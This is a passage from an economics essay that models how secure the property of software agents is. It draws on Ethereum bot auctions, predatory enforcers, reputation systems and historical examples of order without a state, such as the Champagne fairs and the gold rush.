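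Bidding also differs from arming, which in the models uses up both sides' resources whether they win or lose. In the auctions that Adadurov and colleagues describe, a losing bot pays nothing, and the winner's payment goes to the builder, who can spend it on something else. The waste is in what the bots' owners spend on programmers, fast connections and failed attempts, which these payment figures leave out.

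Losers do pay something in other auctions. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) described early contests in which Ethereum bots publicly outbid each other. In one example, the loser paid for 33,547 units of computation and the winner for 113,265. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) found that on Base, a faster network built on Ethereum, the median loser paid 15% of what the winner paid. Losers accounted for 11.4% of fees on contested opportunities, but about four in five opportunities had only one bidder.

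*Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) describes more wasteful bots on fast networks, which repeatedly send transactions without knowing whether they can profit and accept that most will fail. The failed transactions use up network capacity and win nothing, so they are closer to arming than a winning bid is.

The prize also differs, because a price difference belongs to nobody until a bot exploits it. The bots race to claim it and have no output of their own to defend. Their bids show how much rivals will spend to win an unprotected prize, but not how much owners would spend to guard their property.

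Changing the rules of the contest can reduce bidding without making anything more secure. In July 2025 Base replaced one auction every two seconds with ten auctions, each lasting a fifth of a second. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that this lowered the fees paid by the most competitive bots by 59% relative to other busy accounts. The estimate is about a third smaller when they select the bots only by their behaviour before the change. Someone who inferred σ from the bids alone would have wrongly concluded that security had improved.

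### Mixed populations and weak points

Averaging across agents can mislead when a few of them do most of the taking. Suppose penalties would deter 80% of takings by 90 reachable agents and none by 10 unreachable ones. If all 100 would otherwise take equally often, a is 0.72. But if each unreachable agent would take 50 times as often as a reachable one, a is 0.12. With b and c at 0.5, this lowers σ from 0.93 to 0.78 and raises arming from 3.5 to 11. The values of a, b and c should therefore reflect attempts and the money at stake, not the number of agents.

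Averaging over owners also hides differences between them. If 90 owners have a σ of 0.95 and ten have 0.1, the 90 each spend 2.5 on arming and the ten each spend 45. The average of 6.75 is correct, but it doesn't describe any of the owners.

Takings can also move to wherever protection is weakest. Suppose a new check reduces attempts on card payments from 100 a month to 40, but 45 of the other 60 become attempts on cryptocurrency wallets. The check appears to have deterred 60% of attempts if only card payments are counted, but it has deterred only 15% across both kinds of property.

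The same thing can happen within one owner's accounts. Suppose an agent controls 60 in a bank account, 30 in stablecoins and 10 in ether, with σ at 0.95, 0.424 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.71. But if the agent can instantly turn the other assets into ether, a thief who gains control of the agent can too, and σ for the whole 100 may be close to 0.1. A bank that limits or delays such conversions therefore raises σ for the holdings as a whole.

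### Enforcers who take from those they protect

An enforcer strong enough to stop thieves may also be strong enough to rob the owners. Whether the owners are still better off depends on how much it takes. In the model, raising σ from 0.424 to 0.95 increases each party's output from 71.2 to 97.5. An enforcer could take up to 27% of the higher output without leaving the owners worse off than before.

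Herschel Grossman reached a similar conclusion in *Make Us a King* (2002). Producers can gain from a king who cares only about his own consumption, if predators would otherwise be effective enough. Boyce and Bruner (2009), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, are less optimistic. In their model a king can end all conflict, but is tempted to take everything people gain from the peace. They give the example of William the Conqueror, who would grant land, take it back when he needed money and sell it to the highest bidder.

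Competition between protectors need not help. *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) models people who choose between farming and banditry, with farmers dividing their time between work and guarding. In one version, half the people become bandits and the farmers spend half their time guarding, so output is a quarter of what it could be. Lords can protect farmers more efficiently than the farmers can protect themselves, but the lords fight each other over the right to collect tribute. This fighting can use up all the savings and leave people as poor as under anarchy, or poorer.

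That result depends on farmers who cannot leave. Konrad and Skaperdas contrast this case with one in which governments attract mobile people by offering lower taxes. Like those people, an agent's owner who keeps backups can leave a cloud host that demands too much, but the owner of frozen stablecoins cannot leave the issuer.

On Ethereum, bots can have reason to pay builders protection money even when no builder has threatened them. A builder sees each bot's trades before including them, so it could copy a profitable trade and leave the bot with nothing. Adadurov and colleagues model the bot's response. Suppose a trade is worth 100, a normal winning bid is 50, and the builder could capture 74 by copying the trade. A bid of 74 removes the builder's reason to cheat and leaves the bot 26. The normal bid leaves the bot 50, but only if the builder is honest, so the bot should bid 74 if it thinks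 the chance of cheating is above 48%.

They estimate that builders could have gained another $49.4 million by cheating in this way, though this figure doesn't measure actual theft. The estimate also assumes that the bids on the most valuable trades show how much a builder could copy, and those bids might be high for other reasons.

The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power has good reason to protect property, because richer subjects pay more tax. Skaperdas and Vaidya doubt that this is enough, since rulers fear rivals, newly rich subjects may demand a share of power, and a king cannot bind his successor. They credit secure property in modern states to limits on the government, such as separate courts and officials with little discretion. This suggests asking whether anyone can overrule an enforcer of agents' property and whether it competes with those it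 protects. In the simulated town, nobody could overrule the cheating organisation that ran the platform, and it competed with those it was meant to protect.

If an enforcer keeps a share t of the income owners would otherwise have, σ alone will not show the loss. In the first setting, a protector that takes 40% leaves each company with 58.5, less than the 71.2 an unprotected pseudonymous agent has.

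### Order without a state

People have often kept property fairly secure without a state to enforce it. Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, survey research on this, including studies of medieval merchants, diamond dealers and pirates. Boyce and Bruner describe farmers in fifteenth-century Valencia who took turns at an irrigation canal. Each farmer watched the one before them because their own turn was next, and a council of farmers punished waste.

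Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast explained in 1990 how private judges could support trade at the Champagne fairs of medieval France. Merchants who rarely met the same partner twice could pay a judge to check whether a new partner had an unpaid judgment. Only merchants who had requested this check could later bring a complaint. The judge could not seize anything, but a merchant who ignored a judgment would lose future business. A boycott like this counts toward a, because the merchants who refuse to trade are outside the dispute.

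A registry could do the same for agents if a bad record lost them enough business. Suppose cheating gains 100 once, honest trade earns 5 a week, and the business has a 98% chance of continuing each week. The future trade is worth 245, so an agent that would lose all of it should stay honest. But if it can return under a new name and win back customers' trust within ten weeks, it loses only about 45. Cheating becomes unprofitable only if a newcomer needs at least 26 weeks or so to earn that trust. On the blockchain registries described earlier, a new identity and some favourable ratings cost a few cents. Reputation also does little to stop a thief who doesn't need anyone's business.

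The size of the community also matters. In Avinash Dixit's model of trade without reliable courts, from *Lawlessness and Economics* (2004), traders are less likely to hear about cheating that happens far away, so honesty can survive throughout a small community but break down in a larger one. Boyce and Bruner give the example of the California gold rush. Miners protected one another's claims in 1848, when there were at most 10,000 of them, but the system collapsed as tens of thousands more arrived and relied on others to protect claims. Software agents may hear about distant cheating more easily than miners did, but their numbers can also grow much faster.

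Boyce and Bruner's model shows why such protection rarely starts by itself. If people choose their arms and their contributions to common security at the same time, nobody contributes, because this security also protects others from the contributor. They may contribute if they must commit the money before choosing their arms, but this becomes harder as the group grows.

Low spending on arms is poor evidence of strong enforcement, because other norms, such as Skaperdas and Vaidya's rules for dividing insecure income, reduce arming without changing σ. If two parties have a total income of 200 and σ is 0.1, each spends 45 on arming when the division depends entirely on their arms. Each still spends 32 when arms have a weight of 0.72 in the division, which is the lowest weight that keeps the peace if fighting destroys only 2% of the prize.

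Adding official enforcers to a community that already punishes cheats may gain less than the formula suggests. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky compared community punishment with official enforcement in *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020). In their model, enforcers punish cheats because they benefit from continued cooperation. If the community also stopped cooperating whenever somebody cheated, enforcers would have less cooperation to protect and would punish less. So when enforcers are effective enough, the community should let them punish ordinary cheats and withdraw its own cooperation only to discipline the enforcers. When enforcers are weak, the community should keep punishing cheats itself.

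The danger is that traders stop boycotting cheats after a weak enforcer arrives. Suppose boycotts deter half of all takings, so σ is 0.5. A platform then starts blocking 30% of attempts. If the boycotts continued, σ would rise to 0.65. If traders leave enforcement to the platform and a, the share of takings that boycotts deter, falls to 0.2, σ drops to 0.44.
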